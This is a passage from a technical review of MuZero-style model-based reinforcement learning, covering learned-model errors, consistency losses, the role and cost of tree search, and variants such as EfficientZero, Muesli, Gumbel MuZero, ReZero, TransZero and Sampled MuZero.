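| Cart Pole | worked partly, far below the exact rules | better than the prior alone, but well below the exact rules |
| Lunar Lander | failed | better than the prior alone, but well below the exact rules |
| Breakout | failed | no better than the prior alone |

With exact rules, a long enough search should make up for a poor policy prior. He et al. found that without the prior, the learned model's disadvantage relative to the exact rules did not shrink quickly as they added simulations. They concluded that the prior does more in MuZero than speed up the search. The prior is trained on the agent's own searches, so it favours the actions the agent plays, and the model has the most data about those actions.

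In a Cart Pole test after 2,000 training steps, search guided by the policy prior simulated action sequences with smaller model errors than search with equal priors did. Its visit counts also stayed closer to the policy prior. Longer searches rely less on the prior, so the model's errors should affect them more.

He et al. also suggest that the model may contribute little through planning itself. It may help mainly by giving the network a more powerful way to represent policies and values, much as TreeQN's tree can be seen as an unusual network architecture. Hamrick et al. had earlier found that searching during play adds little in most domains once training is over, which fits this suggestion, though the experiments by He et al. do not establish it.

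The planning test was harder on the learned model than MuZero's normal search is. A playout of 128 random actions runs the Lunar Lander model far past the ten steps it was trained on, using the kind of actions it predicts worst. A normal search uses the value network instead of playouts, and with that network the agents played substantially better than their policy priors in all three tasks. But with the same playouts, planning with the exact rules worked much better than planning with the learned model, so the model's errors must account for the difference.

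It is unclear how far the results extend to larger problems. Two of the tasks are tiny, all three are deterministic, and none is a board game. In chess, shogi and Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero with the same number of simulations, so its model was evidently accurate enough for the moves that mattered. MuZero also trained on far more data in those games than the agents in the three tasks did. He and colleagues add that their conclusions may not hold for agents that train the model with additional losses.

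### When a wrong model has a lower loss

More data would reduce the errors that He and colleagues found, but in some versions of the method the loss itself causes errors that more data would not fix. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) studied models that make random predictions, which seem a natural choice for a game with dice. They call a loss *calibrated* if the model with the lowest loss is always a correct one, and they proved that losses of MuZero's type are not calibrated for such models.

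Suppose the next situation has a value of 0 or 10 with equal probability. Training draws one prediction from the model, takes its value, and squares the difference from the value of what really happened. On average this gives

loss = (error in the mean)² + variance of the model's values + variance of the real values

A correct random model, which also predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability, scores 0 + 25 + 25 = 50. A model that always predicts 5 scores 0 + 0 + 25 = 25. The loss penalises the correct model for its randomness, because its prediction and the real outcome are separate draws that disagree half the time.

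So far the harm is limited, since the model that always predicts 5 has the right average and still counts as value equivalent. But there may be no situation in the game worth exactly 5. If the only possible values are 0, 4 and 10, a model that always predicts 4 scores 1 + 0 + 25 = 26. The lowest possible score for a model with the right average is 30, which it gets by predicting 4 five times out of six and 10 otherwise. Training would therefore produce a model that gets the expected value wrong.

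The correction is to draw at least two predictions, average their values, and subtract an estimate of the variance that the model's randomness adds. With two predictions v₁ and v₂ and a real value of v, the corrected loss is

((v₁ + v₂)/2 − v)² − ((v₁ − v₂)/2)²

In the example, the first part averages 37.5 for the correct random model and the second averages 12.5, so the corrected loss is 25. This is now lower than the loss of the model that always predicts 4, which is still 26.

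Training can also distort the value function, even if the random model is perfect. Half the time that the model predicts the situation worth 0, the real game has moved to the one worth 10, and training then pulls the predicted situation's value towards 10. The reverse also happens, so both values drift towards 5. The corrected loss does not fix this, because it checks only the average over the predictions. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and learning values separately, from situations matched with their own outcomes.

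The original MuZero avoids the first fault, even in random games, because its dynamics function returns a single hidden state, which has no variance. The fault does matter for agents that sample their predictions, including a later version of MuZero that models chance events. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that a single state can be enough to predict the right average value one step ahead, provided that situations form a connected range and values change continuously across it. For example, if one state is worth 0 and another is worth 10, a state between them is worth 5. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model.

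The correction clearly helped in small problems. For each setting, Voelcker and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with a few states each. The corrected loss gave the most accurate values except in almost deterministic environments. MuZero's usual loss did badly even in those, because the models started training with very random predictions.

Results in simulated robotics were more mixed. The correction clearly improved agents that used stochastic models and a MuZero-style loss on three humanoid tasks, but it made less difference on four dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with separately learned values did best.

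### How much data costs alone require

Tian and colleagues asked how much data a method like MuZero's needs to find a good controller. In the linear systems they studied, the agent records T steps while acting at random. It then fits a representation function to the total cost over the next few steps, fits the dynamics by predicting the same total from one step later, and computes the best controller for the resulting model. They proved that, with high probability, the gap between this controller's cost and the lowest possible cost shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

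The other factors in the bound are very large. The bound allows the extra cost to grow with the 23rd power of the number of variables in the system's state, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by about 8 million. Real systems may do much better than the bound, but part of the difficulty is inherent in learning from costs. Each step supplies a single number, which depends on products of pairs of entries in the agent's recent history. A history of 100 numbers has 5,050 such products (counting squares), and each needs its own coefficient. Observations supply several numbers per step, and in a linear system each depends on the history more simply.

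The proof also requires that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, because the data would contain no information about a part that never did. It assumes a stable system and leaves out the tree search and the policy predictions. It also doesn't cover MuZero's loss over several steps, because applying the dynamics repeatedly makes the mathematics much harder.

When a model is trained to predict costs only one step ahead, its hidden state can rotate. To correct this, Tian and colleagues compare each predicted hidden state with the one that the representation function computes from the next observation, then fit a matrix that maps the first to the second. This correction uses information from observations that costs do not provide, and a similar comparison has proved very effective in Atari.

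### Matching predictions to later observations

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds such a comparison to MuZero Reanalyze to build the agent EfficientZero. After each of the five unrolled steps, a *consistency loss* compares the hidden state from g with the one that h computes from the real screen at that step. Both states first pass through a small shared network, and the predicted state then passes through a second small network. As in Wang's MooZi, gradients flow only through the predicted state. Random alterations to the images, such as small shifts, improve the result further.

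The reasoning is that rewards, values and policies contain too little information to train a model quickly. Many steps have a reward of zero, and the value targets are unreliable early in training. A hidden state has hundreds of numbers or more, so each screen gives the dynamics function g far more to learn from.

The Atari 100k benchmark limits agents to two hours of play per game. Ye and colleagues report that EfficientZero reached a mean human-normalised score of 194% and a median of 109% on this benchmark, and outscored the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. SPR, the best earlier agent, had a mean of 70% and a median of 42%. DQN reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96%, but used 500 times as much data. EfficientZero V2, a successor to EfficientZero, led the benchmark in mid-2025.

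One of EfficientZero's two other new parts deals with the timing of rewards. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to predict the exact frame when the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the running total of discounted rewards along an unroll, called the *value prefix*, instead of each reward separately. On recorded Pong games, predicting rewards separately fitted the training data better, but predicting the value prefix gave a much smaller error on new data after five steps.

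EfficientZero also corrects for old data. The rewards in an old record came from a weaker policy, so EfficientZero uses fewer of them the older the record is and takes the rest of the value target from a fresh search. In the game Up'n Down, this reduced the average error in the value targets from 0.66 to 0.57.

Ye and colleagues removed one part at a time and trained again:

| Agent on Atari 100k | Mean | Median |
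|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the correction for old data | 147% | 84% |
| Without the value prefix | 148% | 55% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88% | 34% |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |

Removing the consistency loss hurt performance by far the most. EfficientZero's gains over MuZero varied across games. It scored 25,558 in Asterix, compared with 1,734 for MuZero, but the two scored the same in Freeway. In Private Eye, EfficientZero scored 97 and the human tester 69,571. Two hours of play may not contain the rewards an agent needs to learn that game.

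Ye and colleagues trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into screens, to see what the consistency loss changes. It worked well on states computed directly from a screen, with or without the loss. It produced recognisable screens from states predicted by g only if the agent had trained with the loss. The predicted states of the agent trained without the loss may still have contained the information needed to reconstruct the screens. If g and h used different regions of the hidden space, as they did in MountainCar, a decoder suited to one region might fail in the other.

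The benefit of a consistency loss depends on the setting. De Vries and colleagues had tried a similar loss on two small problems without images, with mixed results. In TreeQN, matching predicted states to later screens did not help. Ye and colleagues report that with more data the consistency loss still speeds up training considerably, while the value prefix helps mainly early on and the correction for old data becomes unnecessary. Losses of this kind might also make a model better at judging unfamiliar actions, as He and colleagues suspect but did not test. EfficientZero's scores are consistent with that, but better hidden states as input to f could also explain them.

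The consistency loss removes some of the freedom that value equivalence allows. If h encodes the lamp in the corridor, g must now predict it too. In a random environment, the loss can also bring back the averaging problem of models that predict a single picture. Suppose a ball goes left or right with equal probability, h encodes these outcomes as −1 and 1, and both are worth 10. With a squared-error consistency loss, the best single prediction is the average, 0, which could stand for a ball in the middle that is worth nothing. Voelcker and colleagues show that the value of the average state is guaranteed to equal the average value only if the value is a linear function of the hidden state, and a network may have trouble learning such states in a complicated environment. Even so, their agents made hardly any progress on the humanoid tasks without such a loss.

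## What the tree search adds and what it costs

MuZero uses its search to choose actions, both during and after training, and to produce the targets that train the policy and the value. The search takes a great deal of computation, most of it to simulate moves that the agent never plays. Several groups have since measured how much each use of the search contributes, and found that this varies widely by task.

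### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues first tested a fully trained MuZero with more search time per move. In Go, they had trained it with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds, and its play kept improving up to 10 seconds per move. It also stayed level with AlphaZero, which searched for the same length of time using the exact rules. Errors in the learned model evidently did little harm in Go, though they could easily have spoiled searches of that size.

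The searches also reached further ahead than the five steps for which MuZero unrolls its model in training. Beyond five steps, the dynamics function g was applied to its own predictions more times in a row than the training loss covered.

In Atari, by contrast, longer searches helped little. Across the 57 games, an agent trained with 50 simulations per move scored slightly better with 100, but its score then levelled off and fell a little in much longer searches. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which means playing directly from the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search could add. They think longer searches probably helped so little because the model was less accurate in Atari.

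### Search as a source of training targets

If the trained policy hardly needs search in Atari, search may help mainly during training, by improving that policy. To test this, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective in Ms. Pacman with Q-learning, the model-free method behind R2D2. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the reward that follows it and the estimated value of the next situation. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same, and removed search entirely.

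The Q-learning agent ended with the same score as R2D2, but learned much more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. In the main Atari results, MuZero scored 243,401 in Ms. Pacman and R2D2 scored 42,282. Schrittwieser and colleagues conjecture that search gives the network a clearer signal than Q-learning's noisy, biased targets. The comparison can't confirm this, because the Q-learning agent also lacked a separate policy, a trained model and any search during play.

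"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" also trained several copies of MuZero on Ms. Pacman, each with a different number of simulations per move, and then evaluated them all with 50. Agents trained with more simulations learned faster. But even six per move were enough to learn an effective policy, which the paper found surprising because the game has eight possible actions, too many for six simulations to try each one.

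### Three uses of search, measured separately

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the uses of search that the Q-learning test had mixed together. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks:

- the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, in which the player explores a mine and rescues trapped miners
- Minipacman, a small imitation of Ms. Pacman with a new maze in each game
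- Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle
- Go on a 9×9 board
- three simulated bodies: Acrobot, a double pendulum that has to swing up and balance; Cheetah, which has to run; and Humanoid, which has to stand.

The full agent used 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other environments. It performed strongly in all of them, solving 97% of Sokoban levels, for example, and winning 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program at strong amateur level.

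In the weaker versions, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the search in one or more of its roles. Versions that did not search for training targets looked just one step ahead with the model, and versions that did not search to choose actions sampled them from the policy prior. The researchers scored each version on a scale from 0% (an untrained network) to 100% (the full agent) and took the median over the eight tasks.

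| Targets from search | Search chooses actions in training | Search chooses actions in the test | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Using search to compute training targets adds about 20 points, and so does using it to choose actions during training. Doing both adds about 44. Better targets train the network on what it should have done in situations it has seen. Better actions take the agent into situations that a weaker player would never reach, so it can learn from those too. Search in the final test added less than ten points.

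The version without search also trained its model to predict only one step ahead, while the others trained on five steps, so some of the gap between 46.7% and the next two scores may come from the model's training rather than from the search.

Medians hide a good deal here. The scores for the three middle versions were as follows, with the tasks in order of the last column:

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Both |
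|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |

The result was starkest in Sokoban, where an agent that searched for its moves in training but learned from one-step targets solved nothing when it later played without search. This is probably because a fatal push in Sokoban often looks harmless until several moves later, so a one-step lookahead can detect it only if the value network already gives the resulting position a low value. Hamrick and colleagues did not test this explanation. In Hero and Minipacman, the agent with one-step targets did best. The Hero result may be partly chance, because ten runs of the full agent ended with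 scores between 16,105 and 37,181 points.

To check whether the pattern depended on MuZero's unusual hidden states, Hamrick and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on five tasks with a model that also learned to reconstruct its observations. Learning usually sped up sooner, but search played much the same roles.

### Why Go and Acrobot need search during play

The finished agent depended heavily on search during play in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot. Without search, its win rate against Pachi fell from 72% to 40%, and its Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203. In both tasks, the best run without search scored far below the worst run with it. Search mattered next most in Sokoban, where removing it cut the share of levels solved from 97% to 85%, so the agent failed five times as many levels.

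Almost every game of Go soon reaches a position that was not in the network's training data. The right move can depend on a long exchange of captures in one corner, which the policy network has to evaluate in a single pass but a search can play out. This is why, in the original tests, more search time helped so much in Go and the gap between the raw policy and the search was much larger there than in Ms. Pacman throughout training.

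The same explanation doesn't fit Acrobot, which has few variables and no opponent. Acrobot is hard because the agent can drive only part of the pendulum and earns a reward only when the pendulum is close to upright, an unstable position. Without search, the agent samples each action from its policy prior, and a few poor samples may be enough to lose the balance. Search can correct them by comparing what follows each action. This explanation is a guess, since Hamrick and colleagues don't offer one for Acrobot.

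Search matters even more while the agent is learning Acrobot. When search was used only to compute training targets, the agent never learned to earn any reward, because an untrained policy almost never swings the pendulum up. That version began to earn reward when Hamrick and colleagues added the reconstruction loss. Its usual model had evidently been too poor for the search to pass useful information back from the rare successes.

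### How much lookahead the policy needs

Hamrick and colleagues separately varied how wide or deep the search went and how long it ran during training. They then tested the policy without search to see what it had learned.

The first experiment limited the depth of the tree while keeping the number of simulations the same. A tree only two steps deep was enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still improved results in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, with by far the clearest trend in Go. They made the policy worse in Minipacman and had no reliable effect in the other three tasks.

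The next experiment simplified how the search chooses its branches, applying MuZero's usual selection rule only near the root and sampling actions from the policy prior further down. This made no detectable difference in seven of the tasks. Only Go showed signs of needing careful selection deep in the tree. In the other tasks, a program could therefore explore at the root and follow each action with a few imagined games without storing a tree, which would make it far easier to run in parallel.

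The number of simulations in training mattered everywhere, but not always in the same direction. A larger budget generally produced a better policy, up to a point, and in many tasks too large a budget then made it worse. Ms. Pacman again needed surprisingly little, since two simulations per move were enough to learn well. (In the tests with small budgets, the policy target came from the search's values rather than from its visit counts, which would have been nearly useless after two visits.)

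The same thing happened when trained agents used larger search budgets in play. Hamrick and colleagues tested up to 625 simulations on every task except Go. Scores improved on Acrobot and Sokoban, fell on Minipacman and barely changed on the rest. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the agents' normal budgets. A longer search tries more unlikely actions, so the model errors that He and colleagues measured for those actions may be the reason.

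To test how much of the harm came from the learned model, Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with the real simulator. The harm mostly disappeared, but the median improvement was only about 2 percentage points at 25, 125 and 625 simulations. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. But that agent received only four frames at a time, and the simulator gave the search information those frames don't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

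This suggests that model error does not fully explain the Atari plateau. In most of these tasks, search adds little even with a perfect model, because the policy is already close to the one search would produce.

### When search makes play worse

Results with breadth-first search show that MuZero's tree search relies heavily on the policy prior. Breadth-first search ignores the prior, examines every action at one depth before going deeper, and then picks the action with the highest value. Scores collapsed with any amount of this search, even when it used the real simulator, so errors in the model could not be the cause.

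In Sokoban, a player has five actions, so five steps of breadth-first search try each action once. The program then plays the action whose resulting position the value network scores highest. Hamrick and colleagues found that this was much worse than playing from the policy prior without search.

The fault must lie in the value network, the only learned part that this search uses with the real simulator. The network is trained on situations that the agent reaches. Because the agent avoids most bad actions, the network has had little training on the states they lead to, and it will overrate some of them. A search that tries every action and takes the maximum value will tend to pick actions that lead to these overrated states. MuZero's usual search is safer because the prior keeps it away from most bad actions, and because it averages values instead of taking the highest.

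Hamrick and colleagues examined the common argument that planning should help an agent in unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. With the real simulator it helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Even so, those agents scored well below agents trained on the new kind of maze, and their scores also started to fall at 3,125 simulations. Search can look further ahead in a new maze, but it still evaluates the end of each branch with a value network trained on other mazes.

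### Muesli: a similar model without deep search

If search mostly helps by improving the policy, a cheaper method of improvement might do as well. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, trained a model much like MuZero's and removed the tree. Their agent acts directly from its policy network. In training, it applies the model once for each action and computes

q(a) = r¹ + γv¹

where r¹ is the predicted reward and v¹ the predicted value after that action. It then subtracts the value of the situation itself, which gives the action's *advantage*, and divides by the typical size of an advantage so that the same settings suit every game. The improved policy is

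y(a) ∝ P(a) · exp(clip(advantage, −1, 1))

where "clip" replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1.

For example, suppose two actions have prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 14 and 16. If the situation is worth 14.6 and a typical advantage is 1, the advantages are −0.6 and 1.4, and clipping reduces the second to 1. The new probabilities are 0.32 and 0.68. With these clipping limits, one update can never shift more than about 46% of the probability, however many actions there are and however wrong the values.

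Muesli trains its policy towards y and adds an ordinary policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. This gradient uses real rewards over several steps.

With a network like MuZero's and 200 million frames per game, Muesli reached a median human-normalised score of 1,041% on the 57 Atari games. MuZero scored 1,047%, a difference well within the standard error of 40 points on each score. The MEME paper gives slightly different figures for this comparison. Muesli takes about as much computation as a model-free agent.

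With a smaller network, Muesli beat an agent that used tree search for acting and learning. Limiting that agent's search depth improved its performance, which suggests that the small model was too inaccurate for deep planning.

A model like MuZero's is useful in Atari even without deep search. Muesli unrolls such a model for five steps in training, although the agent never looks more than one step ahead when it acts. When Hessel and colleagues trained the model for only one step, scores fell, and they fell even further when it was no longer trained to predict future policies. Learning to predict several steps ahead therefore improves the network itself, probably because the hidden states have to carry more useful information.

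Muesli's results suggest that one-step lookahead works much better with a good learning rule. Hamrick and colleagues' one-step agent, which reached 46.7%, trained its model for one step and had no policy gradient based on real rewards. When Hessel and colleagues removed the multi-step rewards from Muesli's policy update, its scores dropped a great deal.

In 9×9 Go, however, tree search still helped. After 5 billion frames of self-play, Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi. As far as Hessel and colleagues know, no earlier system had done that from self-play alone without deep search. But an agent that used MuZero's search with 150 simulations was stronger. Adding tree search to the trained Muesli only during play closed part of the gap. The rest presumably came from the stronger agent's use of search during training.

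The Atari result therefore shows that MuZero doesn't need deep search to reach its score at 200 million frames per game. Deep search may still matter with far less data, as in the Atari 100k benchmark.

### Where the computation goes

Each simulation runs g once and f once. With 800 simulations per move, a Go game of 200 moves takes 160,000 runs of each, compared with 200 runs of the network for an agent that plays from its policy alone. In Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations for every action and acts once every four frames, which adds up to 250 billion simulations over 20 billion frames of one Atari game.

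Schrittwieser and colleagues divided the work between two groups of Google's third-generation TPUs.

| | TPUs for self-play | TPUs for training | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each board game | 1,000 | 16 | 800 |
| Each Atari game | 32 | 8 | 50 |

In the board games, more than 98% of the chips were used only for self-play. Atari needs relatively few chips for self-play because its searches are shorter and its hidden states are only 6×6.

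Adding chips lets a program play more games at once but does little to speed up a single move, because MuZero runs its simulations one after another. Each simulation updates the visit counts and average values in the tree, which the next simulation uses to choose its path. Inside a simulation, g also has to compute each hidden state from the previous one. A program can use the chips more fully by batching network calls from many games, but this doesn't give a robot its next action any sooner.

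Reanalyze adds computation because it runs new searches on old positions. Researchers have tried to speed up search by running fewer simulations, reusing the results of earlier ones, and running many at once.

### Gumbel MuZero: learning from a few simulations

With very few simulations, MuZero's usual search can make the policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions. The actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that follows this policy gets 0.2 on average. An agent that uses two simulations to try the two most likely actions, then takes the better one, never tries the third action and so always gets 0. AlphaZero and MuZero add random noise to the policy's probabilities so that the search sometimes tries other actions, but this doesn't guarantee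 an improvement.

Gumbel MuZero changes how the search chooses actions at the root. It works as follows.

**1. The program samples a few actions without replacement.** For each action, it adds a random number g(a) to the network's logit, which is the logarithm of the action's probability up to a constant. It keeps the actions with the highest sums. Because the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each action has the highest sum with exactly the probability the policy gives it. Taking the top two is equivalent to drawing two actions from the policy without replacement.

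In the example, the logits are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the random numbers are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.8, the sums are 0.21, −1.40 and −0.81, so the program keeps the first and third actions. Without a search, it would play the first.

**2. Sequential halving divides the simulations.** The program shares part of its budget equally among the sampled actions, drops the worse half and repeats. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, there are four rounds. The 16 actions get 3 simulations each, the remaining 8 get another 6 each, the next 4 get another 12 each, and the last 2 get another 25 each. Actions that survive longer get more simulations, which helps the program tell the best candidates apart. MuZero's usual rule also tries to avoid bad actions during the search, which is unnecessary at the root because only the final choice matters there.

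**3. Choose an action.** The program ranks the actions by

g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a))

where q(a) is the value from the search and σ is a function that rises with it. In board games, σ multiplies q(a) by 50 plus the number of visits to the most visited action, so the values weigh more in longer searches. With only two actions and two simulations, there is nothing to halve. Each action gets one visit and the factor is 51. The first action still scores 0.21, while the third scores −0.81 + 51 = 50.19, so the agent plays the third.

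**4. Build the training target.** Visit counts would make a poor target because most actions have no visits. Gumbel MuZero instead gives each unvisited action an estimate of the policy's average value, applies σ to all the values, adds the results to the logits and converts the sums into probabilities. In the example, the second action has no visits and gets an estimated value of 0.2. With the gentler scaling that Danihelka and colleagues used for Atari, the scaling factor is 5.1 and the target is 0.015, 0.024 and 0.961. Visit counts would have given the second action a probability of zero.

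The guarantee depends on steps 1 and 3 using the same random numbers. Let A be the action with the highest sum in step 1, which is the action the agent would have played without a search. A is always among the sampled actions. Another action B can overtake A in step 3 only if σ adds more to B than to A, which means B has a higher value. For every draw of the random numbers, the chosen action is therefore at least as good as A, so it is also at least as good on average. In the three-action example, two simulations raise the average result from 0.2 to about 0.49. Drawing the two actions with replacement would give 0.36.

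The proof assumes that the search values are exact, which they never quite are in MuZero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that even such a conditional guarantee is unusual among tree search variants, most of which are heuristics. Gumbel MuZero could still choose badly if its value network overrates rare actions, though it considers far fewer of them than breadth-first search does.

In 9×9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues trained agents with between 2 and 200 simulations per move, then tested them all with 800. The usual MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer training simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pacman, the usual MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. These results fit Schrittwieser and colleagues' success with six simulations, and suggest that MuZero was limited by how it used its visits rather than by a lack of information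 in them.

In 9×9 Go, training steps came 5.9 times as fast with 32 simulations per move as with 200, 11.3 times as fast with 16, and 24.3 times as fast with 4, provided there were enough chips for the training itself. But each step may be less useful, because a shorter search improves the policy less.

At larger scale, the main benefit of the Gumbel versions is that they perform no worse than the originals. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero equalled or exceeded the usual MuZero in full-size Go, and Gumbel AlphaZero did about as well as the original AlphaZero in chess. Danihelka and colleagues also designed a better selection rule for the rest of the tree, but in 9×9 Go it made only a small difference.

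Researchers were still building on this search in late 2026. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tests Gumbel AlphaZero with a range of search budgets in chess and 9×9 Go. It treats the search as policy improvement repeated inside the tree. At each node, the latest values improve the prior, and the improved policy then picks the next branch. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the Gumbel search as one step in a method for continuous actions, and states that the guarantee holds only if the value estimates are reliable.

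### ReZero: reusing one search in the next

The searches from successive positions in a game overlap, but Reanalyze ordinarily searches each position from scratch. *ReZero* (Xuan, Niu and colleagues, 2024) saves some of that work by going through a recorded game backwards.

Suppose the agent moved from position 7 to position 8 in the record. ReZero searches position 8 first and estimates its value as 10. When it searches position 7, it already has a good estimate for the action the agent played there. If the model predicts a reward of 2 for that action and the discount is 0.9, the action's value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Whenever a simulation picks this action, it stops and uses the stored value. If 30 of 50 simulations pick it, only the other 20 have to run the network. Searching in this order is impossible in live play, because position 8 has not happened yet.

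The stored value replaces the usual selection score for the played action, so it could in principle mislead the search. Xuan and colleagues proved that the share of visits to inferior actions still goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. Their proof assumes that the average values inside the tree converge at a certain rate.

When the program searches a sequence backwards, the search of position 7 has to wait for that of position 8, so the program can no longer handle all the positions in one large batch. With small batches, the loss of parallel speed can outweigh the savings. Xuan and colleagues therefore have ReZero reanalyse the entire buffer at intervals, rather than search again before every training step. The buffer contains enough separate games to fill large batches, and ReZero runs fewer searches overall.

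They also removed search from data collection, so the agent plays directly from its policy network. On Atari games, board games and simulated control tasks, they report much faster training with no loss of data efficiency. An earlier result from Hamrick and colleagues suggests some caution. Their agent that used search to compute learning targets, but not to choose actions during training, reached a median of only 68.5% and learned nothing in Acrobot. Frequent reanalysis may make up for part of that, but it can't help the agent learn from rewards it never found.

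### TransZero: expanding many nodes at once

*TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025) removed both reasons why MuZero's simulations have to run in sequence. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, instead of applying g step by step. The transformer takes the root's hidden state and a list of actions, and returns the hidden states for all the actions in one pass. A mask ensures that each prediction depends only on the actions that lead to its node in the tree.

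TransZero expands a complete subtree in each simulation. This visits every action in the subtree equally often, so visit counts are little use for comparing actions. TransZero instead estimates how uncertain each value is, using its variance. An average over many evaluations has a low variance, so a low variance can replace a high count. When the program averages values at a node, it gives more weight to actions with high values and low variance, and it also uses these weights as the training target for the policy.

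| | LunarLander | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move, MuZero | 50 | 25 |
| Simulations per move, TransZero | 2 | 4 |
| Average new nodes per TransZero simulation | 84 | 12 |
| Final reward, MuZero | 220 | 8.5 |
| Final reward, TransZero | 220 | 8.4 |
| Training speed-up | about 11 times | about 2.5 times |

LunarLander is the spacecraft-landing task, and MiniGrid is a small grid with patches of lava. TransZero learned as much from each step of experience as MuZero did. It evaluated more nodes, but a graphics card evaluates 84 nodes almost as quickly as one.

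Malmsten and Böhmer also measured how TransZero's speed advantage might grow with longer searches on a single graphics card. In theory, TransZero could build a tree the size of one from 1,640 MuZero simulations 560 times as fast as MuZero. At 6,170 simulations, the factor fell to 270 because the card ran out of parallel capacity. These figures measure only how fast a tree is built, and nobody has shown that an agent would learn equally well from trees of that shape in a hard game.

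Complete subtrees are practical in both tasks because there are very few actions. In full-size Go, two layers contain about 131,000 nodes, far more than the number at which the speed-up began to shrink. To work there, TransZero would have to leave most moves out of each subtree, as Gumbel MuZero does at the root when it samples 16 moves.

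## Many actions, chance, hidden information and distant rewards

Sampling a few actions at each node saves time in Go, but it is necessary for a robot with many joints because no program could list all the robot's possible actions. MuZero's original design assumes a short list of actions, a single result for each action, players who can see everything that matters, and rewards frequent enough to learn from. Later work has relaxed these assumptions, some much more successfully than others.

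### Many joints at once

A robot arm with three joints, each with seven settings, has 7³ = 343 possible actions at every step, nearly as many as Go. A search tree containing all of them has 117,649 leaves at depth two. With six joints, a single node has 117,649 branches. A simulated humanoid with 21 controls, each with seven settings, has about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ possible actions, far too many for MuZero's prediction function to give each one a probability. Real motors also accept any value within a range, not just seven.

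*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) handles large action spaces with a version of MuZero called Sampled MuZero. Its network gives a probability for each of seven settings per control, so a humanoid with 21 controls needs only 147 outputs. To expand a node, the program draws K actions, picking a setting for every control each time, and adds branches only for those actions.

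The search also needs a corrected policy prior. Imagine a node where one action has a prior probability of 0.2 and 80 others have 0.01 each. Suppose five draws produce the likely action once and four of the others. If the search kept the original probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1, the likely action would get 0.2/0.24, or 0.83. Its high probability would then count twice, since it had already made the action more likely to be drawn. Sampled MuZero instead uses

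corrected prior(a) ∝ P(a) · (share of the K draws that were a) / β(a)

where P(a) is the original prior and β(a) is the probability of drawing a. When the program draws from the prior itself, P and β cancel out and only the share of the draws remains. The likely action gets 0.2, as it should.

The program could instead search with the original prior and correct the visit counts afterwards, but the counts are coarse, and dividing them by small probabilities would magnify the rounding errors. Correcting the prior before the search has nearly the same effect, because in Grill and colleagues' formula for the search policy, each action's probability is proportional to its prior. Hubert and colleagues proved that the sampled result approaches the result for the full set of actions as K grows, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√K.

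In Go, Sampled MuZero came close to the strength of a full search by sampling 50 of the 362 moves. In Ms. Pacman, three samples nearly matched the full set of 18 actions, but two were too few to learn efficiently. On all 20 simulated control tasks played from screen images, Sampled MuZero equalled or beat the published scores of the original Dreamer agent, though the margin ranged from 986 against 499 to 934 against 932. It also beat earlier results on tasks with a 56-control humanoid, using less than a tenth as much experience, but each of those tasks had only one training run.

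The humanoid with 21 controls learned to run with three samples per node, and using more than ten did not improve the result. A few samples are probably enough because they come from the policy. Each search only has to find a slightly better action, and training then shifts the next samples towards it.

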